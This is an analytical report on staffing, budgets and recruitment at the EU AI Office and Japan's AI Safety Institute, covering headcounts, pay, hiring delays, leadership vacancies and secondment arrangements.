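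Few of the 53 can have arrived as net additions by August 2026, since the whole Office had grown by fewer than 20.

The figure of 38 comes from *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, an Associated Press report of 31 July. McNeil (2026) wrote that the EU was expanding the AI Office with an additional 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. The headcounts make it very unlikely that a new team had just started work, as this wording suggests. Virkkunen had already said earlier in the summer that the Office had more than 140 people, and it had about 145 a few days after McNeil's report. If the 71 people in the two enforcement units included 38 newcomers, those units would previously have had 33 people between them, fewer than Virkkunen had counted in the AI Safety unit alone.

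The 38 are most likely the contract agents the Commission plans to recruit in 2027. Politis reported the same week that the two units would get about 40 additional positions in 2027, and the Commission's call for applicants gives the same estimate. One reporter may have received the exact number of planned posts and others a rounded one. The 38 could also be a garbled headcount of the existing safety unit. Either way, the number adds no one to the total.

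The Commission had filled none of the 2027 posts by August 2026, because it was still taking applications.

It is harder to establish whether these 40 posts are part of the 53, but the dates and job descriptions suggest that at least some are. The Commission wants the recruits to enforce the AI Act as a whole, which since the omnibus includes the centralised supervision for which it planned the 53 posts. The 2027 budget is also the first that the EU will adopt since the agreement on the omnibus. The Commission has announced 53 new posts since November 2025 if all 40 are part of the 53, and about 93 if none are.

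The Office also fills individual vacancies outside these rounds. In the summer of 2026 the European Commission advertised one legal officer job in A.2, with a deadline of 17 August and the same kind of contract as the 2027 posts. The required qualifications were nearly the same as for the legal officers in the larger call, but the advertisement did not make the job conditional on a future budget, so this was probably an existing post that had fallen vacant.

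If the Commission recruits all 40 and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027 and the whole Office about 185. Voss recalls that in December 2023 the Commission promised 80 additional staff to implement the AI Act, and objects that it spread its recruits over the whole Office, including teams for international coordination and "AI for societal good". In July 2026 the two enforcement units had 71 people, nine fewer than the 80 promised, even counting everyone who had transferred from elsewhere in the Commission. The actual shortfall is probably smaller, because staff in other units also do some work on the Act.

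### The money

The only figure publicly discussed for the AI Office's budget is €46.5 million, which comes from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. Transformer compared it with the £100 million that the British institute had at its start, so it is probably starting money for several years rather than an annual budget. The figure also does not show how much goes on salaries.

Salaries are small compared with that sum. At the current basic pay for a contract agent in grade 14, about €60,000 a year, 40 recruits would cost €2.4 million a year. The real cost is higher because the Commission also pays allowances and social insurance contributions, and provides offices and computers. Even double that amount would be small for a body that can fine the largest technology companies 3% of their turnover.

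The obstacle is that someone has to set the money aside every year. Members of the European Parliament tried to address this in the omnibus by proposing that the AI Office should have adequate human, financial and technical resources and enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. But they added that this was "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the clause would not itself fund any posts. That funding will depend on the annual budget and the long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

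### Estimates of how many people it needs

Voss and four other MEPs warned the Commission in May 2026 that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. Critics' estimates of the staff it needs are 200, 160 and more than 150.

The oldest figure is from Voss, who demanded in December 2024 that units A.2 and A.3 have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. He took the number from the team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which Virkkunen had promised to bring to 200 by the same date. The Commission was doubling that team from 100 people in 2024 and already had 150 in January 2025, according to *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine* (Steger and Khan, 2025), a question to the Commission from two MEPs who opposed the expansion.

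The analogy has some merit. Under both laws the Commission directly supervises very large technology companies, and Christoph calls the DSA the closest precedent for the AI Office's work. But the figure of 200 was itself a political target for a different job. Voss did not estimate how many hours it takes to supervise an AI company, or argue that supervising a model takes as many people as supervising a platform. His number is better read as a statement that the EU should give AI the same priority as social media. Compared with that number, the two units were about 130 people short in July 2026, and they would still be almost 90 short with all the 2027 recruits.

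Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. Christoph reports that Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget appear inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but he gives no calculation behind the 160. The number covers only people who supervise general-purpose AI models, so the comparable figure is the 36 in the safety unit plus whoever in A.2 works on such models, not the 160 that the whole Office would have reached under its 2025 hiring plan.

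According to AI Founders, eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030. Pour Demain recommended the same number by the same year, and the signatories almost certainly took both from it. The letter therefore shows support for Pour Demain's recommendation but is not a second estimate.

Dagens PS gives the figure of more than 150 directly after an estimate that 35 people work on the most powerful models. It credits the 35 to an AI researcher called Théophile Touzet, possibly a mistake for Chloé Touzet, the policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, whom The Next Web quotes on the attack on Hugging Face. It does not make clear whether the figure of more than 150 also comes from Touzet, or explain how anyone arrived at it. The figure is so close to Pour Demain's that the two may have the same origin.

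The three figures agree, but they can't be counted as independent estimates. Two of them may be the same recommendation, and the third takes its target from another law. The people who proposed them all want stricter enforcement.

The AI Safety unit could reach 160 people by the end of 2030 at the Office's recent rate of growth. If Voss's 85 is right, the Office grew by about 60 people in the 20 months to August 2026, or 36 a year. To grow from 36 to 160 people, the unit would have to add about 28 a year. The Commission would have to put more than three-quarters of the Office's recent annual growth into this one unit, and find specialists who are much scarcer than the lawyers and policy officers who made up part of that growth. The extra 124 people would cost about €7.5 million a year in basic salary as grade-14 contract agents, or about €11.7 million as temporary agents in grade AD7.

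An estimate of how many staff the Office needs should start from its workload. Suppose ten companies each release three important models a year, and the Office tests each model for four systemic risks. That makes 120 evaluations a year. If each takes one person three months, and a person has ten working months a year after leave and training, the Office needs 36 evaluators. If each takes six months, it needs 72. Evaluations alone would justify 160 people only if each took more than 13 months of one person's work.

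These inputs are invented, but they show which facts the argument depends on. Ten is the number of companies that received the Commission's safety questions in August 2026. The number of releases and the time per evaluation are guesses, and a new test that specialists have to build takes far longer than repeating an existing one. The calculation also leaves out the staff who read companies' reports, answer alerts, investigate incidents and defend the Commission's findings against a company's experts.

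The Act does not require the Office to test every release. If it tests two or three models a year and otherwise reviews what companies submit, 36 people might be enough for the testing, provided most of them are evaluators. If it wants to check the main claims about every leading model before or soon after release, it needs several times as many. The critics' figures make sense only for the second role, and the Commission has not said publicly which role it is hiring for.

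## Why posts stayed empty: testimony, departures and data on where AI specialists go

In the autumn of 2025, more than a year after it opened, the AI Office had no permanent head for its AI Safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. People who follow the Office blamed low pay, slow selection, the need to live in Brussels, and the citizenship rule combined with an informal wish to balance the 27 nationalities.

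Four of the five main witnesses spoke to Transformer for the same article. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who played a key part in the AI Act, wants to see the law enforced. Risto Uuk heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce the risks of powerful technologies and funds Transformer's publisher. András Baneth, the consultant on EU staffing, and Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the technology think tank interface, have no obvious stake in the size of the Office. The fifth witness, Jimmy Farrell, works for Pour Demain, the think tank that wants 160 staff supervising general-purpose AI. None of the five hires staff for the Office, and none described turning down a job there.

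### Pay

McNamara told Transformer that people in almost any other sector would consider the Office's salaries good, but that they do not compete with what AI experts earn. Job postings at the time offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, about €46,500 to €101,500 at the exchange rate used elsewhere in the article. The upper end is close to the starting pay of the highest contract-agent grade, about €99,000. The lower end is below the €53,400 that a graduate in grade 13 now earns, so the range probably included some jobs below graduate level.

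Technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, according to Transformer, and a few have received hundreds of millions of dollars. A $1 million package is more than eight times the top of the Office's range. Low EU tax narrows the gap only a little. The Polish engineer described earlier takes home about €57,000 ($67,000) a year, while a company employee who lost half of a $1 million package to tax would still keep more than seven times as much.

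But few of the people the Office could hire have such an offer. The seven-figure packages go to staff at a handful of companies and usually include shares that may lose value. A penetration tester at a Belgian bank or a postdoctoral researcher in Munich would compare the Office's offer with a much lower salary. The pay gap therefore matters most for people who have already tested models inside a leading AI company, whose experience the Office particularly needs.

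The best data on how well the EU attracts specialists come from the European Court of Auditors (2024), which reviewed selection procedures at several EU institutions between 2019 and 2023. It estimated that an institution needs 9 to 12 candidates per post to have a real choice. For some very specialised IT profiles, the institutions had only four to six applicants for each place on the list of successful candidates, even though they offered higher grades than usual. General administrative jobs do not seem to have the same problem. Only about 30% of the Commission's and the Council's recruits at AD5, a grade that requires no work experience, were under 30, so many older candidates must have been willing to accept an entry-level grade.

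The auditors studied IT staff across the institutions before the AI Office had hired anyone, and they did not separate pay from other reasons for not applying. But they cited a 2022 Commission report that found a strong negative correlation between applications from a member state and net earnings and job prospects there. This supports the pay explanation, since AI specialists have good prospects almost everywhere.

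Part of the pay gap results from the Commission's own choice. According to the European Court of Auditors, institutions can adjust the grade of temporary agents to the labour market if they have the budget, and they often advertise such jobs at AD6 to AD8 or even AD9. The Commission instead hired its technology specialists as contract agents, who earn less. Even AD9 starts at about €121,000 a year, which is good pay for a university researcher but not for someone with an offer from Anthropic. Managers cannot make up the difference with performance bonuses because the Staff Regulations do not allow them.

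Public sector jobs usually make up for lower pay with job security, but the Office can offer contract agents little of it. A technology specialist who has to leave after six years gives up a company salary without gaining a permanent civil service career. Farrell called for "administrative innovation", including competitive salaries and secure contracts, according to a Politico report that the Greek news site ot.gr retold in August 2026.

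### Slow selection

Uuk told Transformer that some potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited for the Commission to process their applications. The process takes several months, according to the article, which does not include the number of people who dropped out.

The dates of the first recruitment round show that it could take longer than that. Applications for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024, according to the University of Groningen's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024), and the European Commission was still recruiting from that call in December, more than eight months later. The Commission can fill posts one at a time from a pool of applicants, so many recruits may have started well before then, and the dates don't show how long a typical recruit waited.

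Competitions for permanent officials are much slower. The EU has not yet managed to cut their length from 15 months to six, according to The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report*. EPSO announced a series of IT competitions in February 2022 and finished them in spring 2024. In the meantime, the institutions hired IT specialists as temporary staff. The AI Office mostly avoids these delays because contract agents do not have to pass a full competition. The slow competitions help explain why the Office offers specialists temporary contracts, but not why it takes months to fill a contract post.

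The Commission has made the competitions somewhat easier for specialists, who now need only pass the cognitive tests. Their scores no longer affect their ranking, according to a reply to the European Parliament (European Commission, 2026). A strong engineer who is mediocre at timed reasoning puzzles therefore has a better chance, but the change does not shorten the wait for a contract at the AI Office.

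Delay probably harms the quality of recruits more than their number. Someone with three other offers will not wait eight months, so the Office can lose the candidate it most wanted and eventually fill the post with someone who had no other offers.

### Citizenship and national balance

The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI specialists, although the law allows exceptions. In 2023, after choosing Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist, the Commission argued that the institutions may employ people from outside the EU, under certain conditions, if the service needs them (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). She would have had a say in penalties against large American technology companies. French President Emmanuel Macron was among the critics of the choice, and Scott Morton withdrew.

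An American who evaluated models from OpenAI or Anthropic for the AI Office would be open to the same objection. The Scott Morton affair suggests the main obstacle to an exception is political. Any manager who asked for one would have to expect a public row, even over a job far less prominent than hers. In 2025 the Commission told Euronews it would prefer a European as lead scientific adviser.

Pal told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is "very small", and that the Office would struggle to find people even if it could hire more. She gave no figure, and the claim can't be judged without one. The Commission expects about 40 openings in 2027, some of them for lawyers. If a few hundred EU citizens have run serious model evaluations, the Office needs to persuade only a small share of them. If there are only a few dozen, and most already work at AI companies or for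 the British government, higher pay would mainly move the same people from one organisation that evaluates models to another.

The evidence that national balance slows recruitment is weaker. Transformer made that claim without attributing it to anyone, and Baneth, the only person it quoted on the subject, described no case in which a wish for diversity had delayed or prevented an appointment.

To balance nationalities, the EU institutions compare each nationality's share of staff with a guiding rate, and some require departments to interview at least one candidate from a less represented country, according to the European Court of Auditors. In 2024 the European Parliament held separate competitions for Dutch, Austrian and Luxembourg nationals, which two member states challenged in court. But interviewing one more candidate takes little time, and the department can still choose someone else.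 The interview requirement may even help the AI Office, because several under-represented countries, such as Germany and the Netherlands, have universities that are strong in computer science.

### Brussels as a workplace

According to Pal, sought-after European AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay or settle in London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona. Baneth told Transformer that people with the right niche expertise are already hard to find, and that asking for EU citizenship and a willingness to move to Brussels makes the search harder.

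Three of Pal's five European cities are in the EU. Paris and Amsterdam are a short train journey from Brussels, so distance alone is unlikely to put off someone who lives in either city. In a city with many AI employers, an engineer can also change jobs without moving house, which matters more to someone on a one-year contract than to an official with a job for life.

The European Court of Auditors found that candidates refused jobs in Luxembourg, the EU's other large administrative centre, where housing is expensive, more often than jobs in Brussels. The auditors warned against reading much into this, because the Parliament and the Commission had only about 100 refusals in four years and the institutions did not count them consistently. Refusals also leave out people who did not apply because they disliked the idea of Brussels.

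The institutions let staff telework, in some cases from outside their place of employment, but they do not always mention this in vacancy notices. The AI Office advertises possible telework without saying how much of it an evaluator could do from Paris or Barcelona. Evaluators could do some of the work, such as reviewing a company's report, anywhere with a secure connection, but tests on a company's unreleased model may require a secure site.

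### The two leadership posts

For its first year and a half, the AI Office had neither a head of its AI Safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, the two senior people it needed for its work on the most capable models.

Before the Office opened, three members of the European Parliament from different parties used a parliamentary question to press the Commission to choose an international expert with a proven record as the Office's director (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*). The Commission gave the job to Lucilla Sioli, already its director for AI and digital industry. By the middle of June 2024, it had also named the heads of the regulatory, robotics, innovation and societal-benefit units, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). The posts of safety head and adviser were still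 open, and an internal source did not expect names before that summer.

Sioli ran the AI Safety unit herself until the end of 2025. That December, the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, to head it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). He took over in January 2026. ot.gr and the Croatian site tportal, both drawing on the same Politico report, describe him as a long-serving Commission official who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and funding programmes. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

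Low pay, the citizenship rule and the Brussels location do not explain this vacancy well, because a Commission official eventually filled it. Outside candidates may have turned the job down first, but none has said so publicly. The Commission may also have spent 18 months hoping to hire an outsider, or it may have been slow to decide. In either case, the long vacancy is poor evidence of a shortage of engineers.

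**Lead scientific adviser.** The Commission first looked for an adviser among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel of the Center for Future Generations, the think tank that published the €46.5 million budget figure, objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* a few months after the Office opened. They argued that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a scientist of the necessary standard, since a suitable candidate could earn six or seven figures at an AI company. They added that a weak choice would make it harder to attract other scientists, because the adviser would influence hiring. The British and American institutes, they pointed out, had quickly hired researchers from leading AI companies.

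The Commission accepted applications for the post from November to December 2024. It wanted someone to lead the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, with a focus on testing models alongside the AI Safety unit. Kroet reported in May 2025, less than three months before the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect, that the Commission had received "dozens of applications" but had not chosen anyone. The post was still vacant when Delescluse got his job that December.

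Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, now holds the post, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The announcement is undated, but it links the appointment to the start of enforcement, which suggests about August 2026. If so, the Commission took around 20 months from the application deadline to the announcement.

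Dozens of people applied for one post, well above the auditors' minimum of 9 to 12, so it did not stay empty for lack of applicants. Most may have been unsuitable, or the Commission's preferred candidate may have refused or taken a long time to free himself from other work. The Commission has said only that the recruitment was continuing.

The reports on the two posts do not include the Commission's reasons for turning to insiders. One possible reason is that it often advertises a post inside the EU institutions before it looks elsewhere. An official also has a practical advantage as head of the AI Safety unit. The unit now runs investigations that companies can challenge in court, and someone who knows the Commission's procedures is less likely to make a mistake that a company's lawyers can use. At an event in London in early 2026, Delescluse warned companies that the unit could use its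 formal powers if necessary.

This argument is much weaker for a scientific adviser, whose job is to judge whether a test is sound. Petropoulos and Reddel got the outcome they wanted for that post, since Abate came from a university. Their warning that the Office would struggle to attract talent without a well-qualified leader is harder to test. The Commission recruited its first 27 technology specialists before it filled either post, so the vacancies did not stop recruitment. A better-known leader might still have attracted more experienced people.

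### Who joined and who left

Some of the few specialists whose names are public have unusually relevant experience. The AI Safety unit's first staff member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, an American research organisation. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK AI Security Institute, and Simon Möller came from Google in Zurich, where he almost certainly earned more. Wout Schellaert, who joined the Commission in early 2025, carried out safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside consultant in 2023.

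These hires show that the salary and the move to Brussels do not put off every experienced candidate. They are weaker evidence about the unit as a whole, because the Commission does not publish the names of junior officials, and the names that reach the press tend to belong to people who speak at conferences or have a prominent past employer.

Schellaert confirmed to Politico in the summer of 2026 that he had recently left. He had stayed about a year and a half, so the six-year limit for contract agents did not force him out. The reports do not include his reason for leaving or his next employer.

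At least two members of the Office moved to the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. That is a small loss for an office of more than 125 people, but if both were among the 27 technology specialists, the Office lost 7% of them to one competitor within a year. The British institute can pay more than ordinary civil service rates, and for many technical jobs it can hire people of nearly any nationality. The two may equally have preferred research to regulation, or London to Brussels. Grosse-Holz moved from the British institute to the Office, so better terms in London do not always decide where specialists go.

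When a specialist leaves, the Office loses knowledge of the test software and of what companies have disclosed in confidence, which a successor needs months to rebuild. The European Court of Auditors warned of the same risk wherever departments depend on temporary staff. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) argued that it could manage the risk by spreading temporary staff across departments, having them work alongside officials and organising proper handovers. The first measure is hard to apply in a small specialist unit whose evaluators are on temporary contracts.

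### Offers and refusals

The clearest case of AI specialists refusing public jobs comes from Italy. The Garante, the country's data protection authority, briefly banned ChatGPT in 2023 and then tried to hire four AI experts. More than a dozen candidates turned the job down, according to International Employment Lawyer, a legal news site.

The Garante received at least three refusals for each of its four posts, so even if it eventually filled them all, no more than a quarter of the people it approached can have accepted. It evidently found people it wanted but failed to persuade them, so a shortage of suitable candidates cannot be the whole explanation. The published summary gives no reasons for the refusals. The case shows that such refusals can be common, but the AI Office's experience may differ, because the Garante is an Italian employer with its own salaries and contracts, and its recruits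 would have done different work from the Office's evaluators.

EU institutions report far fewer refusals. The European Court of Auditors found rates of between 2% and 15%, depending on how an institution counted. At 15%, an employer that made 16 offers would expect two or three refusals, compared with the dozen or more in Italy. But these rates cover all kinds of jobs, and some institutions record a refusal only when the recruitment has reached the last stage and is already in their computer system. Such a count would miss the applicants Uuk described, who took other jobs while they waited.

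The Commission told the auditors that it was meeting its recruitment goals, but agreed to analyse why people reject its job offers, with a target date of December 2025. It also agreed to discuss with the other institutions why some competitions attract few applicants. Separate results for technology specialists would be more useful than further interviews with outside experts.

The total of 27 recruits from 2024 does not show whether the Office was short of posts or of candidates. For example, if 600 people applied, 100 of them had relevant experience, and the Office made 30 offers, of which three were refused, then it had plenty of choice and the number of posts limited its growth. If instead 150 people applied, 50 had relevant experience, and all 50 received offers but 23 refused, then the Office ran out of experienced candidates and lost almost half of them because of its pay, location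 or slow procedure. In either case, an outside expert could sincerely say that the Office was struggling to compete for talent.

Even the second set of numbers would not show whether pay, the Brussels location or delay put people off. To find out, the Commission would have to ask the 23 people why they refused and where they went instead, and count those who withdrew before they received an offer. This would still leave out the specialists who never applied. Only a survey of people who already evaluate models, at companies, universities and other governments' institutes, could show how many of them would consider the job and on what terms.

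## Japan and Korea: institutes inside existing public agencies

Japan and Korea put their institutes inside existing public agencies, whereas the AI Office asks specialists to give up a job for an initial one-year contract. Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The institute fills many posts with people on loan from ministries, companies and national laboratories. Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory that already employed about 1,900 researchers.

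### Who works at the Japanese institute

Twelve Japanese ministries and agencies and five public research bodies take part in Japan's AI safety institute, AISI Japan. According to the institute's July 2026 overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*, a conference of these members sets government policy on AI safety, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat. The institute's director chairs a steering committee that discusses the main project decisions. The staff who do the daily work are within IPA.

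All of them have the status of IPA employees, according to AISI Japan's hiring and secondment guide, *AISIで一緒に未来をつくりませんか* (2025). Many also have another employer. Specialists from companies usually come on secondment, under a contract in which IPA pays the company a salary that IPA sets. They work full time at the institute but spend one day a month back at the company to report and hear what the company needs. People with rare skills can instead work at the institute two or three days a week.

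Some staff work for both AISI Japan and another public body, such as IPA itself or the research institute RIKEN. The institute can also appoint outside experts and pay them by the hour. Companies send people to work unpaid in its working groups on subjects such as robotics and health care. More than 30 organisations take part in these groups, according to the institute's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026).

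The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, also has a second job, as group chief data officer of SOMPO Holdings, the parent company of the insurer Sompo Japan. She joined IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo in 1999 and moved to Sompo Japan in 2021. Japan therefore gets part of the time of an executive it probably could not hire full-time on an agency salary.

Kenji Hiramoto, a deputy director who also headed a centre at IPA, was still running the institute's secretariat in February 2026. By July another deputy director, a former internal affairs ministry official called Nishimura, was in charge. The December guide listed no second post for Nishimura, so the institute probably has a full-time manager during the period when it is supposed to grow fastest.

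### Pay, nationality and place of work

AISI Japan's guide does not list pay bands. For secondees, IPA's salary may matter less than their company's. Suppose IPA pays ¥8 million a year for a post and the engineer earns ¥12 million at the company. If the company leaves the engineer's pay unchanged, it contributes ¥4 million a year to the institute's work. These figures are invented, but a company that lends a sought-after specialist could easily face such a gap.

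In return, companies' employees work with experts from many backgrounds and can share what they learn, as long as it is not confidential. Companies can also suggest what the institute should build, though the institute decides whether to do so. They get priority when requesting its staff as seminar speakers.

Secondment therefore lets the institute use people who earn more than its own pay scale allows, which the AI Office cannot do with its contract agents. But it depends on companies being willing to lend staff, and it does little for researchers who want to leave a university or return from an American laboratory to join the institute as its own employees.

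In December 2025 a policy group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) took up that problem and called for the institute to be able to hire AI experts from Japan and abroad on flexible annual salaries above civil service pay. In January 2026 the government told the economy ministry and IPA to adjust IPA's pay system and other rules to allow this, according to the Cabinet Office document *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. The change may be important because it concerns an agency's internal rules, whereas the EU would need the Parliament and the Council to change its salary table.

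The hiring guide contains no citizenship condition, and the LDP's wish to recruit from abroad suggests that foreigners are welcome in principle. Language is probably a bigger barrier, because the guide is in Japanese and much of the work consists of writing guidance for Japanese companies. The institute also asks for a score of about 730 out of 990 on TOEIC, an English test, or at least a willingness to read English. Foreign recruits may also face limits on sensitive work, since the Cabinet Office wants to use Japan's security clearance system to protect the institute's information.

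Staff normally work in the office. The institute allows telework when a person's circumstances or duties justify it, and invites people who would need to work remotely to discuss it. An engineer at a Tokyo company can join IPA on secondment without moving, since IPA is also in Tokyo, while the Polish engineer in the earlier example has to move to another country.

### Headcount and technical staff

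The Japanese government has published several counts of the institute's staff, all between 30 and 35 people. The counts differ mainly because many of the staff work part-time or also hold other posts.

| Date | Staff | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 35, of whom 20 full-time | Official count | AISI Japan |
| February 2026 | About 20 full-time and 10 concurrent | Deputy director's statement | Mynavi News |
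| March 2026 | About 30, including part-timers | Official count | AISI Japan |
| April 2026 | 31, including concurrent posts | Official count | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| Fiscal year 2026 | 60 | Target | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| Fiscal year 2028 | 100 | Target | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| No date | 200 | Prime minister's instruction | Japan's Cabinet Office |

The institute had about 20 full-time staff throughout the winter. This figure is a better measure of its size than total headcount, because someone who works two days a week fills less than half a post.

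In its annual report, the institute compares its 30 staff with about 200 at the British institute, 60 at the American one and 60 at the AI Office. The AI Office figure is far below the Commission's count of more than 140 and closer to the 71 people who enforce the AI Act in units A.2 and A.3, so the institute may have left out the rest of the Office.

In a 2026 interview with Mynavi News, *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI*, Hiramoto said that officials from technology and security ministries at first made policy, while specialists from companies, public agencies and national laboratories did the technical work. More recently, the institute has also recruited from ministries that mainly use AI. This may help it write practical guidance, but it does not add people who can test a model.

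The government has not published a count of technical staff, but two rough calculations suggest a range of ten to 14. In December 2025 the institute had seven teams, two of which, the technical and security teams, were meant to build test environments and look for weaknesses in AI systems. If the 35 staff were spread evenly, these two teams had ten people between them. The second calculation is based on the British institute, where the Cabinet Office counts 90 experts among more than 200 staff. The same share of 31 people would be 14. Some of these people would be part-timers, and some would have experience in research or security but not in running evaluations.

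Japan's Cabinet Office takes a harsher view of what these people can do, judging in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026) that the institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. It gave two examples of work that others did and the institute released under its own name. The National Institute of Informatics, one of the five partner bodies, prepared data for making the output of Japanese-language models safer, which the institute supplied to other countries. Companies including the electronics group NEC developed a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful information, which the institute published. The Cabinet Office also said that nobody at the institute was examining models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions.

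The institute's annual report is more favourable. The institute released an open-source evaluation tool with test data in September 2025, took part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, and sent a team to a red-teaming contest in Singapore in January 2026. Its staff also wrote a survey of known attacks on AI systems. Hiramoto told Mynavi News that other countries see the institute as a small team that works very hard.

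The two accounts are compatible. The tool released in September 2025 is probably the one that the contractors built, and commissioning a tool takes different skills from writing one. The Cabinet Office had some reason to stress the institute's weaknesses, because the LDP wanted to make it one of the institute's supervising ministries. But the institute lists the ability to run its own evaluations among its future goals, so the Cabinet Office's main criticism is probably fair.

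It attributed this to the institute having too few people and too little money. It reported no posts left unfilled and no candidates who had turned the institute down. The LDP's call for higher salaries shows that politicians expected ordinary pay to be a problem, but the evidence for a shortage of posts in Japan is much stronger than for a shortage of candidates.

### The plan to reach 200 staff

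In early December 2025 the government planned to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). On 19 December the LDP group also called for doubling the staff, from 30 people to 60. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the ministers for AI strategy and the economy to bring together people from industry, universities and every ministry, and to aim for 200 staff, as many as the British institute has.

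In its roadmap, the Cabinet Office foresees 60 staff in the fiscal year ending March 2027 and 100 by the fiscal year ending March 2029, but it gives no date for reaching the prime minister's figure of 200. At that pace of 20 more people a year, the institute would reach 200 in the fiscal year ending March 2034, so the prime minister's figure is better read as a statement of priority than as a hiring plan.

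The institute was recruiting researchers and engineers, and the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one to two years each. It began sending the requests in mid-February 2026 and wanted the officials to arrive between April and July. The number was still under discussion in April, but the planned duties show what kind of people it had in mind:

| Duties of the 13 officials | Posts |
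|---|---|
| Guidelines for sectors such as health care, robotics, finance and education; data quality; certification | 5 |
| Running the institute: planning, accounts, contracts, personnel | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Relations with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how people use and misuse AI | 1 |

At most the three security posts require someone who can test a model, and even those could go to officials who mainly coordinate with the police and the defence ministry. If all 13 officials arrived and nobody left, the institute would have about 44 staff and would need 16 more to reach 60, and almost all the new testers would have to be among those 16.

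The institute's overview of July 2026 gives no headcount, so it does not show whether the ministries sent the 13 officials. It does show that the teams have been reorganised into three groups, for strategic planning, evaluation research and safety verification. Two of these names refer to testing, which fits the government's wish for an institute that can evaluate models itself, but renaming teams does not in itself add testing staff.

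By then, money was no longer the most obvious limit on staffing. A supplementary budget for fiscal year 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion (about £44 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses) to strengthen the institute, 23 times the ¥380 million it had received from the previous year's supplementary budget. If a new member of staff costs ¥15 million a year, including office space and insurance, thirty more people would cost ¥450 million a year, about 5% of the new money.

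However, a supplementary budget is a one-time grant and does not guarantee the next year's salaries. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that the institute needed stable funding. It was considering regular operating grants from itself and the economy ministry, and a change in the law to make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor. Until that funding is secure, one- or two-year secondments are easier to promise than permanent jobs.

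*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan by Japan's economy ministry (METI), describes funding that passes from the Cabinet Office through METI to IPA, and then to private contractors. By March 2027 the contractors are to help produce a guide and a testing tool for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), three sets of training and test data, and a program for evaluating models. The plan also covers the design of a certification scheme.

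Using contractors can produce useful tools quickly, but the institute still needs staff to write the specifications, choose the companies and check what they deliver, including whether the data contain errors or a tool underestimates what a model can do. An institute that relies on contractors because it has few evaluators is poorly placed to judge their work.

The roadmap also includes evaluating, within about three years, whether AI systems can help people make chemical or biological weapons. The institute also wants to test new products from companies with which it has a cooperation agreement. It signed one with Anthropic in October 2025. The Cabinet Office lists the agreed subjects as sharing information and good practice, developing evaluation tools and exchanging views on where the technology is heading. The list does not include access to unreleased models. Even with access, the institute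 would need biologists and chemists for the weapons evaluations, and none of the 13 posts is for either.

### What secondment costs

A secondee to IPA can keep their old job and return to it, perhaps with better prospects, which removes a difficulty the AI Office has not solved. If employer and employee both like the idea, they can agree quickly.

The drawback of secondment is turnover. If 13 officials stay for 18 months on average, about nine leave every year. If each successor needs three months to learn the work, the institute loses a sixth of every secondee's time, plus the time colleagues spend on training.

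An official who arrived in July 2026 for one year will leave in July 2027, a few months after the institute is due to finish building its first evaluation environment under the Cabinet Office's plan. One who stays for two years will leave in July 2028, when the institute should be running evaluations in earnest. Most people hired now to prepare for that work will be gone when it starts, unless the ministries extend their postings.

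Some of this turnover is intended to benefit the government as a whole. The LDP group argued that every ministry should send people to the institute because each needs its own specialists in AI safety. An official who returns to the health ministry after two years can judge medical AI better, but the institute has to train a replacement.

Borrowing staff from companies creates a different risk, because the institute may assess products that those companies make or sell. The Cabinet Office describes the institute as a neutral, expert public third party that checks the safety of AI, but the institute's guide lists AI developers and start-ups among the places where it expects to find technical staff. An engineer on loan from an AI developer could help write the criteria by which companies later test that developer's model, and might favor the employer's testing methods without intending to.

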